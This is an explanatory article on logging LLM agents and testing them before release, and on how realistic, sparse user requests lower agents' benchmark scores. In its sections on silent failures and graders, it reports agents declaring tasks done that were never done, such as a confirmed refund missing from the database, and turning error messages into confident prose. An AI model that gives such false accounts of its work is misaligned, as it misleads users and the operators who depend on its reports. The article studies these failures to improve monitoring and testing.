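# Logging and pre-deployment testing of LLM agents with realistic user requests

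## What happens when an LLM agent answers a request, and what can be recorded?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop and can search for information, call tools and act before it replies. Companies use such agents to answer customers, edit software and do office work. Logging means recording what the agent did on each request. Pre-deployment testing means running the agent on prepared requests before a new version reaches its users. Both matter because an agent can go wrong in many places. For example, it can search for the wrong thing, misread a good source, call a tool with a wrong argument, or report work it never did. Anyone who operates an agent therefore has to decide what to record, so that somebody can later find the cause of a failure, and what to test with, so that a good score before release predicts good service after it.

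### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer its customer chat, and a customer writes, "Please cancel order 4471, which has not shipped, and refund the full amount to the card I paid with." This message is the request, meaning what the user writes to the agent, exactly as typed. It is also a clean request, meaning one that is complete, consistent and well written. The record to keep at this point is the time the request arrived and its raw text, saved before any software corrects, translates or shortens it.

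The model always receives that text as part of a context, which is all the text that reaches it at one step. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists system instructions, tools, external data and the message history among the ingredients. For the shop, the context might include a rule about refunds, the customer's earlier messages and a list of tools with their descriptions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the program inserts the permissions in force, any standing instructions and the current working directory ahead of the user's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The record of this step is the context as sent, together with the versions of the instructions, the tools and the model.

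A complete record of what the model received can be hard to get. In Codex, OpenAI's server arranges the opening items of the prompt and controls the content of the system message, so a log on the user's machine may lack part of the model's input. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex also replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. After that, a log of the visible conversation no longer matches the model's context.

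The model now produces output, which in an agent can be a tool call instead of an answer. The surrounding program executes the call, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

In the shop, the model first writes a search query, such as "refund before shipping", and the program runs it against the help pages. The search returns three passages, which the program gives to the model. A document, passage or web page that a search returns and the program gives to the model is called a retrieved source. The exact query and the text of the passages at that moment are both worth recording, because the search may have missed the right page or found an outdated one, and the shop may later edit the page.

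With the refund policy in its context, the model requests a call to the tool that cancels orders, then one to the tool that issues refunds. Some agents check such calls before running them. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, places a validation step between the proposed action and its execution, with heavier checks for payments and other actions that are hard to undo. The log can hold the proposed call, the result of the check and the tool's output.

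But the tool has also changed something outside the agent, such as the status of an order or the balance on a card. Only the shop's database and its payment provider can confirm that change. Logs that cover both the agent and these outside systems are uncommon. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging methods record from inside the agent's software. A smaller group records at the agent's boundary with tools and other systems, and only a few methods do both.

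Finally, the agent sends its reply: "I have cancelled order 4471 and refunded $62 to your card." The operator also keeps the exact text of this reply.

A trace is the ordered record of every step the agent took on one request. Tracing software usually stores it as a tree of entries called spans. Each span records one model call, tool call or other operation, with its timing and status. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a paper on finding faults from traces, reports that a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, and that a representative run of one agent, SQLAssistant, has 64.

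Even a long trace is incomplete. The logs that Wang and colleagues compared commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer include the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions behind its actions. Some of this material never reaches the operator in readable form. Codex, for example, receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. Researchers have built software that infers likely reasons for an agent's actions from the recorded inputs and outputs. These inferences can help an engineer, but an auditor should not treat them as a record of the run.

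### Monitoring, debugging and audit

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around language models, lists debugging, compliance auditing and analysis after an incident as uses for these records. The uses differ in how much of the record is needed and who has to be able to read it.

Monitoring means continuously checking whether the service is working. The shop's operator watches response times, the share of tool calls that fail and the number of refunds per hour. These are aggregate figures, so the operator doesn't have to read any conversations.

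Debugging starts from one bad run. When a customer does not get her refund, for example, an engineer searches the trace of that run for the component and step at which things went wrong, because totals across runs don't show this. Researchers call this search failure attribution.

In an audit, someone who did not build the system must use its records to reconstruct what happened and judge whether it was acceptable. This requires an audit trail, which consists of traces and version records kept for that purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar definition for computer systems in general. One definition in its glossary entry for *audit trail* describes a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of events.

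Traces alone don't record everything needed to investigate a bad answer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose assistant answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable for her income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the model was live in that channel, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the release, and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. Even a full log of the conversation contains almost none of this information, which in many organisations is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper therefore proposes recording approvals and waivers in the audit trail alongside the technical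 events, in a form that reveals any later tampering.

The boundary between monitoring and audit is not settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on a literature review and three workshops, uses "monitoring" for any measurement after deployment. One of its six categories is adherence to laws and standards, which many people would call auditing. Workshop participants asked how monitoring and auditing differ, and the report lists their relationship as an open question. Here, "monitoring" has a narrower meaning that corresponds roughly to two of the six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, and whether its infrastructure delivers consistent service.

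### Why ordinary software logs fall short

Engineers who run conventional software can manage with short logs that record each request, each error and some timings, because they can reproduce a failure by running the program again with the same input. Steinder and Franke (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, a position paper from IBM, that agents undermine this approach in several ways.

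The same input can give different outputs because a language model samples its text from a distribution. The customer's message may lead to a botched refund on Monday and a correct one when the engineer tries it on Tuesday. A fault that occurs in nine runs out of ten will usually recur on a rerun, so Steinder and Franke's claim that rerunning an agent does not reproduce its failures is a little too strong. The claim is right for rarer faults, and for those the trace of the original run may be the only evidence.

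A wrong answer also raises no error. Ordinary monitoring treats the web's status code 200 as a sign of health, but the code shows only that a server handled the request, and a fluent wrong answer arrives with the same code as a correct one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that confirms a changed reservation and a $686 refund while the database contains no trace of either. The paper also measures how common such false success is on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where a grader can inspect the database. Among agent designs that explicitly declare a task complete, false success made up 75.8% of failures. (This is a share of the failures, not of all runs.)

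Sometimes the tool is at fault. For example, the agent looks up order 4471 and gets a well-formed record for order 4417. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent fault" for the cause of a result that looks successful but does not answer the request. At a fault rate of 25%, an agent with no protection had an error rate of 24.6%, so nearly every fault seems to have led to a wrong answer. A guard that checked each result and withheld the bad ones cut wrong answers to 3.3%, but the agent then answered only 67% of the tasks.

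Conventional checks did little better in one system that its operator followed over time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines silent failures in a personal-assistant agent with roughly 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. People looking at the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the tests and health checks kept passing during most incidents. In the class of failure that Wu considers most dangerous, the language model turned an error message into plausible prose and delivered it to the user as content. This is one researcher's account of one system, so the 70% may not hold elsewhere, but the same kind of failure can happen in any LLM agent because the model can draw on any error text in its context when it writes.

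The cause of a failure may lie many steps before the symptom. Steinder and Franke give the example of an outdated memory entry at step 3 that surfaces as a failure at step 18. In the shop, the search might return last year's refund policy, which the model follows faithfully, refusing the refund several steps later. An engineer who looks only at the refusal will suspect the model's judgement. If the retrieved passage was recorded, the engineer will see that the model followed the text it had, and will fix the search index.

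### What a pre-deployment test consists of

A pre-deployment test has four parts: a set of requests (the test set), an environment where the agent can act, a grader and a score. A grader is a program or language model that labels outputs as acceptable or not. For the shop, the test set would include the cancellation request, the environment would be a copy of the order database, and the grader could be a short program that checks that order 4471 was cancelled and the right amount refunded. The score would be the share of attempts that pass.

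Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether a reservation exists. Graders written as programs are cheap to run and give repeatable results, but they reject good answers that their programmers did not foresee. In one airline task from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader marked it as a failure. Language models are better at grading free-form answers, but their verdicts vary between runs and someone has to calibrate them against human judgement. They can also mistake an agent's confident assertions for evidence that it finished the job, as some did in the τ²-bench results in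 *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*.

Since outputs vary, a single attempt is weak evidence. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed, if the attempts are independent). Anthropic recommends several attempts per task for this reason, and notes that consistency matters most for customer-facing agents.

Many requests also take more than one message to resolve, so a test may need somebody on the other side of the conversation. One option is a simulated user, a language model that plays the user in a test. Another is replay, in which the tester gives a new model the beginning of a logged conversation and generates its next response. (This differs from rerunning a failed request to reproduce a bug.)

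The choice of requests can make tests less like real use. Anthropic advises test writers to remove ambiguity, so that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt and the task description makes clear everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, shows that a capable agent can otherwise fail through no fault of its own, for example when a task requires a script without giving a file path and the grader checks only one path. The advice is sound for measurement, because a vague task mixes the test writer's mistakes with the agent's, but it also fills test sets with clear requests. Real requests can be underspecified, meaning that they leave out information needed to carry them out correctly. For example, a customer with two open orders might type "cancel my order pls". A perfect score on a test request that names order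 4471 is no evidence of what the agent will do with that message.

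## How do real requests differ from the questions in test sets?

### Why test questions come out clean

Test writers remove ambiguity from questions so that graders can grade the answers clearly. Many test sets for language models reuse exam questions, which are usually unambiguous already because examiners have to mark every candidate with the same answer key.

Coding tests often start from public bug reports. SWE-bench, the best-known family of such tests, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the code as it stood before anyone resolved the issue. The agent reads the issue and edits the code. The grader then runs software tests that the agent never sees. Some of these tests come from the change that the project's developers accepted, and they check whether the agent has resolved the issue.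 Others check that the rest of the code still works.

These hidden tests can check for things that the issue does not mention. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the scikit-learn software library. A user reports that a function ignores its "copy" parameter and asks whether they missed something. To pass, the agent has to add a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a later discussion, which the agent cannot read.

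OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to find tasks like this one. Three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% overall, mostly for underspecified issues or unfair tests. The final set, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so OpenAI had probably removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. But the same filter also removes vague requests like those users send.

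SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, adds to each issue a list of requirements describing the behaviour the hidden tests check, but some ambiguity remains. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some of them because the hidden tests enforce requirements that the agent cannot reasonably infer. Developers originally wrote these issues for each other, often as part of a long exchange, so they make poor stand-alone instructions. Writing tasks from scratch does not fully solve the problem. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, whose creators wrote and reviewed the prompts themselves.

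So test questions are only relatively clean. An ambiguous one is unfair because the hidden tests are fixed: they don't allow for several different results, and the agent gets no further explanation. A user who leaves something out of a real request may be happy with any of several results, or may explain further when the first is wrong.

### What developers type

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides real requests to compare with test questions. It contains sessions between developers and coding agents, collected from public GitHub repositories whose owners had switched on a recording tool. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers removed personal details using the same procedure as WildChat, a public collection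 of chatbot conversations. The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, so they may not write like other programmers, let alone like an online shop's customers.

The most detailed comparison with test questions is *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, August 2026). It starts with the first request from each of the 5,851 sessions in an earlier snapshot of SWE-chat and keeps only the 1,589 that ask for a bug fix or new code.

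More than half of these entries were not the user's own writing. A language model had written 542 of them, nearly all of which were plans that Claude Code had drawn up and the log had recorded as user messages. Another 273 contained text that a tool had inserted. After removing these and 56 other unsuitable entries, Kim and colleagues had 718 requests written by people. Anyone who studies an agent's logs could wrongly treat every entry under "user" as a request.

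The study compared the 718 requests with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. A language model, GPT-5.4, sorted the content of each text into types of information. For a bug, the types were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment, and anything else, such as links and dates. For a new feature, the types were the feature itself, the motivation for it, and anything else.

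Of the real requests, 64% contained only a statement of the problem or feature, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark problems. If we include texts that added some information to that statement, the shares rise to 88% and 7%. The table gives the share of texts that contain each of the other types of information.

| Type of information | Real requests | SWE-bench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
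| Bugs: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bugs: software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bugs: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Features: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Some of this gap comes from the benchmark's creators rather than the people who filed the issues. For SWE-Bench Pro, Kim and colleagues merged each issue with its added list of requirements before sorting the content. This is the right choice for describing what an agent receives in the test, but it probably exaggerates how often developers state the desired behaviour when reporting bugs to each other.

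The real requests are shorter than the questions in four common coding benchmarks, but by less than one might expect. They average 1,427 characters, while the benchmark averages range from 1,672 to 2,776. This is probably partly because developers paste in long error messages. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one task in a test set built by Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, consists of a stack trace (the list of function calls that were active when a program crashed) and the single word "fix". Such a request can run to thousands of characters without any description of what the user wants to happen instead.

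Real requests also differ from benchmark problems in style. A classifier labelled 87% of the real requests as casual and 94% of the benchmark problems as formal. About half of the real requests contain a command ("fix this"), while nearly nine in ten benchmark problems rely on statements ("this function fails when..."). These labels are somewhat rough. On a sample of real requests, two people agreed about formality only 82% of the time, and the classifier matched their final verdict 88% of the time, but errors of that size are too small to explain the contrast.

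A user who writes a sparse first message may still be careful. Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort whole sessions by the user's behaviour, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting the details. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of all prompts. Much of what the first message leaves out therefore probably arrives later, as corrections. In SWE-bench, the agent gets one text and no further messages, so it never receives such corrections.

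SWE-bench does not cover everything developers ask for. The most common specific purpose in SWE-chat was understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, while debugging and writing new code accounted for 12.1% each. The comparison between real requests and benchmark problems therefore leaves out most of what people use these agents for.

### The same tasks with realistic requests

Sparse requests might matter little if agents can fill in the missing details themselves. To test this, Kim and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only the requests. The effect would be hard to measure by comparing scores on real requests with scores on benchmark problems, because the tasks would differ in difficulty as well as wording.

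The researchers found 302 benchmark problems that contained every type of information in their scheme. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the software environment, which the researchers could add from the test setup. A language model checked the results and rejected 22, which left 381 tasks (192 bugs and 189 features). For each task, GPT-5.4 sorted the original sentences by type of information and rephrased them in the most common style in SWE-chat, with instructions to leave code, error messages and file paths unchanged. The researchers could then combine the pieces into shorter or longer versions of one request. All versions of a task share code, a reference solution and hidden tests.

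One of these tasks comes from *glossary duplicate term with a different case*, an issue that the GitHub user williamdes (2020) filed against Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. Sphinx had failed to build a glossary containing both "MySQL" and "mysql".

| | Original issue | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The pasted warning: "duplicate term description of mysql, other instance in glossary" | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing.", followed by the same warning |
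| Steps to reproduce | Commands that download the affected project, install Sphinx and build the documentation | None |
| Desired behaviour | "MySQL != mysql term right ?" | None |

The original isn't especially polished, and most of its structure comes from the headings of a standard form. But an agent can learn from its half-line about the desired behaviour that the two spellings are separate terms. With the realistic version, the agent has to work out whether Sphinx should accept both entries or handle the clash some other way.

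For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues chose one version of each task so that the mix of requests resembled the mix in SWE-chat. Nearly three quarters of the requests described only the problem or feature, and the rest included additional information. Seven models attempted each original and realistic request three times, using the same simple agent program. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the change in percentage points, calculated from unrounded percentages.

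| Model | Original | Realistic | Change | Change, bugs | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
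| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model scored lower on the realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average, and each lost 10% to 16% of its original score. Scores fell by an average of 9.1 points on bugs and 3.7 points on features. Six of the seven models also cost more to run on the realistic requests, by about 6% on average, apparently because the agents took extra steps to explore the code. This exploration did not make up for the missing information.

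The ranking also changed on the realistic requests. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. MiMo's lead over Qwen is only half a point, which is within the variation between runs, so the two appear about equally good. Qwen's higher original score was therefore not a good reason to pay more for it.

The 6.4-point fall is an uncertain estimate of the loss in real use. The original requests were unusually complete, because the researchers could only use problems that contained every type of information, so the fall from an average SWE-bench problem might be smaller. On the other hand, the rewrites are tidy. GPT-5.4 gave them all the most common style, which is casual, commanding and confident, and the target style did not include typing errors, contradictions or abandoned sentences. Human raters confirmed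 that the rewrites were usually closer to the target than the originals were, but this does not show that the rewrites could pass for real requests. The tasks are also all in English.

Another difficulty is that the hidden tests stayed the same when the requests became shorter, so some of them now check for behaviour that the request no longer mentions. An agent can fail such a test with a solution that the user would have accepted. The problem is probably worst for tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the deleted text included requirements that describe what the tests check. Strictly speaking, the experiment measures how often an agent guesses what the original developers wanted. A real user might be easier to satisfy and could correct the agent partway through the task.

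Finally, the seven models Kim and colleagues tested do not include the strongest of their time, and they name GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among those they left out. The stronger models in their sample lost about as large a share of their score as the weaker ones. These data therefore show no sign that the problem fades as models improve, though the range of models is narrow.

### Which missing information matters

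The researchers next removed one type of information at a time (ablation) to see which omissions caused the fall. They did this with the two DeepSeek models and the two MiMo models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 57.8% of the bugs when the casually worded request contained all the information. It solved 55.9% without the additional information, 56.6% without the software environment as well, and still 56.6% without the steps to reproduce the bug. Deleting the desired behaviour too, which left only the problem, lowered the score to 48.1%. The other three models showed much the same pattern. The last deletion lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for all four models. The earlier three deletions together lowered scores by 1.8 points.

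A plausible explanation is that an agent can often reproduce a bug without instructions, by running the code and inspecting its environment, but cannot find out what the user wants in the same way. In further results for the two DeepSeek models, steps to reproduce the bug seem to help little, if at all, even when the request does not state the desired behaviour. Adding the steps to a bare statement of the problem left the score of V4 Pro almost unchanged (from 48.1% to 47.9%) and raised that of V4 Flash by about two points. These are averages, and the steps may be essential for some bugs.

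For feature requests, the motivation had a smaller and less certain effect. Leaving it out lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but most of that came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points. The other three models lost between 1.8 and 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a feature request already describes the desired behaviour, so the user has less to add.

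Rewriting the original problems in a casual style, with all the same information, made little difference. The average change was zero on bugs and a loss of 1.8 points on features, where results ranged from a 3.9-point loss for MiMo V2.5 to a 0.7-point gain for DeepSeek V4 Flash. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Developers apparently don't need to write formal reports for their agents, but they should state what they expected to happen. For bugs, requests with the problem and the desired behaviour scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher than requests with the problem and additional information, yet real users supply additional information about five times as often as the desired behaviour.

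### Why an earlier study found a larger gap

Ten months before RealSWE, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang reported a much larger effect in *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025). They also rewrote GitHub issues as realistic requests, based on telemetry (automatically collected usage data) from a popular coding assistant. They concluded that the original issues overestimate some models' ability by more than 50% on public benchmarks. On a private benchmark of C# programming tasks, the overestimate was only about 10–16%.

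The two studies express their results differently. In RealSWE, models lose an average of 13.6% of their original score, so the original score is about 16% higher than the realistic one. RealSWE uses public issues, but its result looks similar to the private result in *Saving SWE-Bench*. The 50% figure applies only to "some models", so comparing it with an average makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

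Part of the remaining difference may come from how the requests were rewritten. Kim and colleagues point out that the rewrites in *Saving SWE-Bench* changed several properties of a request at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the fall in performance. In their own ablations, removing the desired behaviour from a request lowered performance far more than changing its tone. RealSWE also keeps error messages and file paths word for word. These can help an agent find the right part of the code, so a rewrite that cut them would make the task harder.

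Memorisation could explain why public benchmarks showed the larger gap. Public issues and their solutions often end up in models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a test, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. A model that recognises an issue may do well on the original wording and lose that advantage when somebody rewrites it, whereas on a private benchmark it has no such advantage to lose.

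The evidence for this explanation is mixed, however. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.2 recalled one solution from a task number and a short snippet of the issue, so a brief request may be enough for a model to recall a memorised solution. If memorisation were the main cause, RealSWE should also show a large gap, unless the preserved error messages and paths helped the models to recognise the issues. The private benchmark differs from the public ones in programming language and projects as well as in secrecy.

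The age of the models is another possible explanation. *Saving SWE-Bench* appeared in October 2025, and its models may have been worse at working out what a user wants. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presents a newer coding benchmark, claims that the best current models need much less guidance than existing benchmarks give them. FrontierCode's task descriptions are a third as long as those of SWE-Bench Pro. But Cognition is describing its own product, and strong and weak models had similar relative losses in RealSWE, which does not support the claim. Running the same models on both sets of rewrites would help separate the effect of the models from that of the rewriting.

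Companies with their own users can avoid rewriting. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes the internal test set that contains the one-word "fix" request. Cursor builds it from its own engineers' sessions, so the requests are real and come from outside public repositories. However, outsiders cannot inspect the tasks, and people who build a coding agent are probably better than most at giving it instructions.

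### Students' questions to a university chatbot

Coding is the best-measured case, but a similar gap appears outside coding. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They used a Google tool to generate 1,851 test questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, a common way to test such systems before release. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know, and received 322 different questions from 89 people.

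The generated questions average 15.7 words, while the students' questions average 6.8. A typical generated question is a full sentence about which administrative requirements students must meet before registering for the next semester. The students wrote things like "Session end date?" or "Timetable?". The topics also differ, with class schedules accounting for 27% of the students' questions but only 8% of the generated ones.

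Kucia and Gawlik then tested three versions of the chatbot's search system. For the generated questions, the right page was among the first five results 82–90% of the time. For the students' questions, this fell to 53–55%. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5%. Choosing a version by its results on the generated questions would have meant picking the slowest of the three, which did no better than the others on the students' questions.

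This study compares different questions, whereas RealSWE compares two wordings of the same one, so wording may explain only part of the fall. The fall remained when the researchers compared questions within the same category, so the mix of topics can't fully explain it. The students were also answering a survey, and they might write differently to a chatbot.

Those search scores cover only the 165 student questions that had a matching page. The other 157, or 49%, had none because they required current or personal information that the documents lacked, or were too ambiguous to match to a single document. The generated questions all came from the documents, so every one had an answer there. The generated set therefore could not test whether the chatbot responds that it has no answer when it should, as it should have for many of these students' questions.

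## Which defects in a request do agents handle worst?

RealSWE measured how much one defect, missing information, hurts agents' performance in one kind of work. But users also contradict themselves, mention options that do not exist, change their minds and misspell words, and an agent may handle some of these defects well and others badly. An operator who knows which defects do the most damage can prioritize requests with those defects when building a test set.

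### Seven kinds of defect

*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' behaviour into one ideal class and six defective ones. The table adds surface errors, which this scheme omits, and gives an example of each defect from a customer of the online shop.

| Defect | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "cancel my order pls", from a customer with two open orders | Find the missing detail or ask for it |
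| Contradiction | "Cancel everything in order 4471, but I still need the lamp by Friday." | Notice the conflict and find out which instruction counts |
| False or invented details | "Use your instant refund option", when the shop has no such option | Check the detail against the tools and records |
| Surplus information | A long story about moving house, with the cancellation in the middle | Pick out the request |
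| Changed goal | "Cancel order 4471. Actually, wait, does the lamp come in green?" | Work out which goals still stand |
| Hostile tone | "THIRD time asking. Cancel 4471, or are you all useless?" | Do the task and ignore the tone |
| Surface errors (typos, grammar, dialect) | "plz cancle ordr 4471 an refund my crad" | Recover the intended words |

A rambling, rude or misspelt request usually still contains everything the agent needs, but an underspecified one lacks details that the agent has to get from the order database, an earlier message or the customer. The categories can overlap, since a customer who types 4417 instead of 4471 has made a typo but has also given the agent a false detail that looks valid. One message can have several defects.

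### Missing information costs the most in RUT-Bench

Yang and colleagues built RUT-Bench, a test released in June 2026, to compare these defects on the same tasks. It has 234 tasks in 59 simulated systems from areas such as healthcare, finance and travel. Language models wrote each system as a small program with its own records and tools. The models then wrote the tasks, a correct sequence of tool calls for each one (about six on average) and a clean dialogue in which a user asks for the task. A model then rewrote each clean dialogue six times, with a different defect each time and the same expected result. This gives seven versions of each task, or 1,638 test items.

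An attempt passes if the agent makes all the essential tool calls in a permitted order and leaves the records in the expected state. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that 19 models completed.

| Version of the request | 5 proprietary models | 7 large open models | 7 smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 42.9 | 36.4 | 16.4 |
| Changed goal | 39.3 | 31.0 | 12.6 |
| Hostile tone | 38.1 | 31.6 | 12.6 |
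| Surplus information | 35.9 | 28.6 | 12.0 |
| Contradiction | 33.7 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
| Invented details | 31.8 | 26.5 | 11.3 |
| Missing information | 23.5 | 17.8 | 7.3 |

Missing information reduced the proprietary models' success rate by 45% relative to ideal requests, while the other defects reduced it by between 8% and 26%. It was the worst defect for 17 of the 19 models. The exceptions, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B, did worst on invented details, where DeepSeek's success rate fell from 41.9% to 19.7%. Some models also handled the other defects unevenly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell by a third on contradictions, but it completed only two fewer of the 234 tasks on changed goals.

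The scores on ideal requests are very low, partly because the grader is strict. Yang and colleagues had a language model classify the failures of four of the tested models, and the most common failure was calling tools in the wrong order, such as changing a record before looking it up. According to their instructions for this analysis, some tools with names like "get" or "search" count internally as changes to the records, so an agent can break the ordering rule by calling what looks like a harmless lookup. The comparison between defects is more trustworthy than the absolute scores because all seven versions of a task have the same grader.

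A more serious problem is that the agent apparently could not get answers to its questions. The user's messages are fixed in advance, and the paper describes no simulated user who would reply if the agent asked which appointment to cancel. The model that removed information was told to keep the task recoverable "through context or clarification". If a task was recoverable only through clarification, an agent that asked a sensible question would have failed, as would one that guessed wrongly. Yang and colleagues criticise models for stopping too early and relying on the user to clarify, but with a real customer that would sometimes be right.

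The results for contradictions have the same problem. A customer who asks for two incompatible things should probably get a question in reply, but the grader still scores the agent on completing the original task. In the "changed goal" dialogues, the rewriting model added a side request without replacing the main one, so the small loss on them is not evidence about customers who really change their minds.

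### How an average can hide failing users

The harm that a defect does to a service depends on how often it occurs as well as how often the agent then fails. If every request belongs to exactly one class, the two combine in a weighted average:

overall success = sum over all classes of (share of requests in the class × success rate in the class)

To estimate how common each defect is, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 random English dialogues from WildChat. It classed 22.6% as defective, most often for missing information, followed by surplus information and invented details. This figure is rough because GPT-5.4 had instructions to withhold a label when the evidence was weak, which may have lowered the count, and because people write differently to a general chatbot than to a shop's customer service.

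Now take GPT-5.4 as the agent. It completed 44.0% of the tasks with ideal requests and 24.8% with underspecified ones. As a pessimistic assumption, treat the whole 22.6% as underspecified:

0.774 × 44.0% + 0.226 × 24.8% = 34.1% + 5.6% = 39.7%

Overall success falls by only 4.3 points, which an operator might not notice, because chance could move a score of 44% on a 234-request test by about six points in either direction. But the users who leave something out fail 75% of the time instead of 56%. If they are mostly the same people each time, such as customers who write from a phone or in a second language, the service is much worse for them than it is on average.

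Average success can also rise while the agent serves these users worse. Suppose a new version gains two points on ideal requests and loses five on underspecified ones. With the shares above, overall success rises by 0.4 points (0.774 × 2 − 0.226 × 5), so a team that chose between versions by overall success would favour the new one.

The result depends heavily on the share of each kind of request. In RealSWE, 64% of developers' first requests stated only the problem or feature. If 64% of requests lowered GPT-5.4's success rate as much as the underspecified ones in RUT-Bench do, its overall success rate would be 31.7%. This is only an illustration, because a sparse bug report differs from a dialogue with essential details removed. RUT-Bench's overall score gives all seven classes equal weight, so six sevenths of the requests are defective. GPT-5.4's overall score of 37.3% is therefore useful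 for comparing models, but it does not predict success with real users.

### Damage to the request and to the rest of the context

A customer's message may be perfect while something else in the agent's context is wrong. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) compares damage to four inputs: the request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. The study damages each input by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error, which gives 12 combinations.

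The tasks come from two existing tests. APEX-Agents covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its grader gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers long tasks across software applications and is graded pass or fail. A language model wrote the damaged versions of the tasks, and another checked that each one changed a single input, kept the goal and left the task solvable. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each test, once in the clean version and once in each of 12 damaged versions. Unlike in RUT-Bench, a simulated user supplied the information removed from a task if the agent asked for it.

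Every model did worse on the damaged versions. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. The losses varied widely between models. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest score on clean requests, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 on damaged ones, while the closely related V4 Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. More capable models tended to lose less, but with ten models the trend was not statistically significant.

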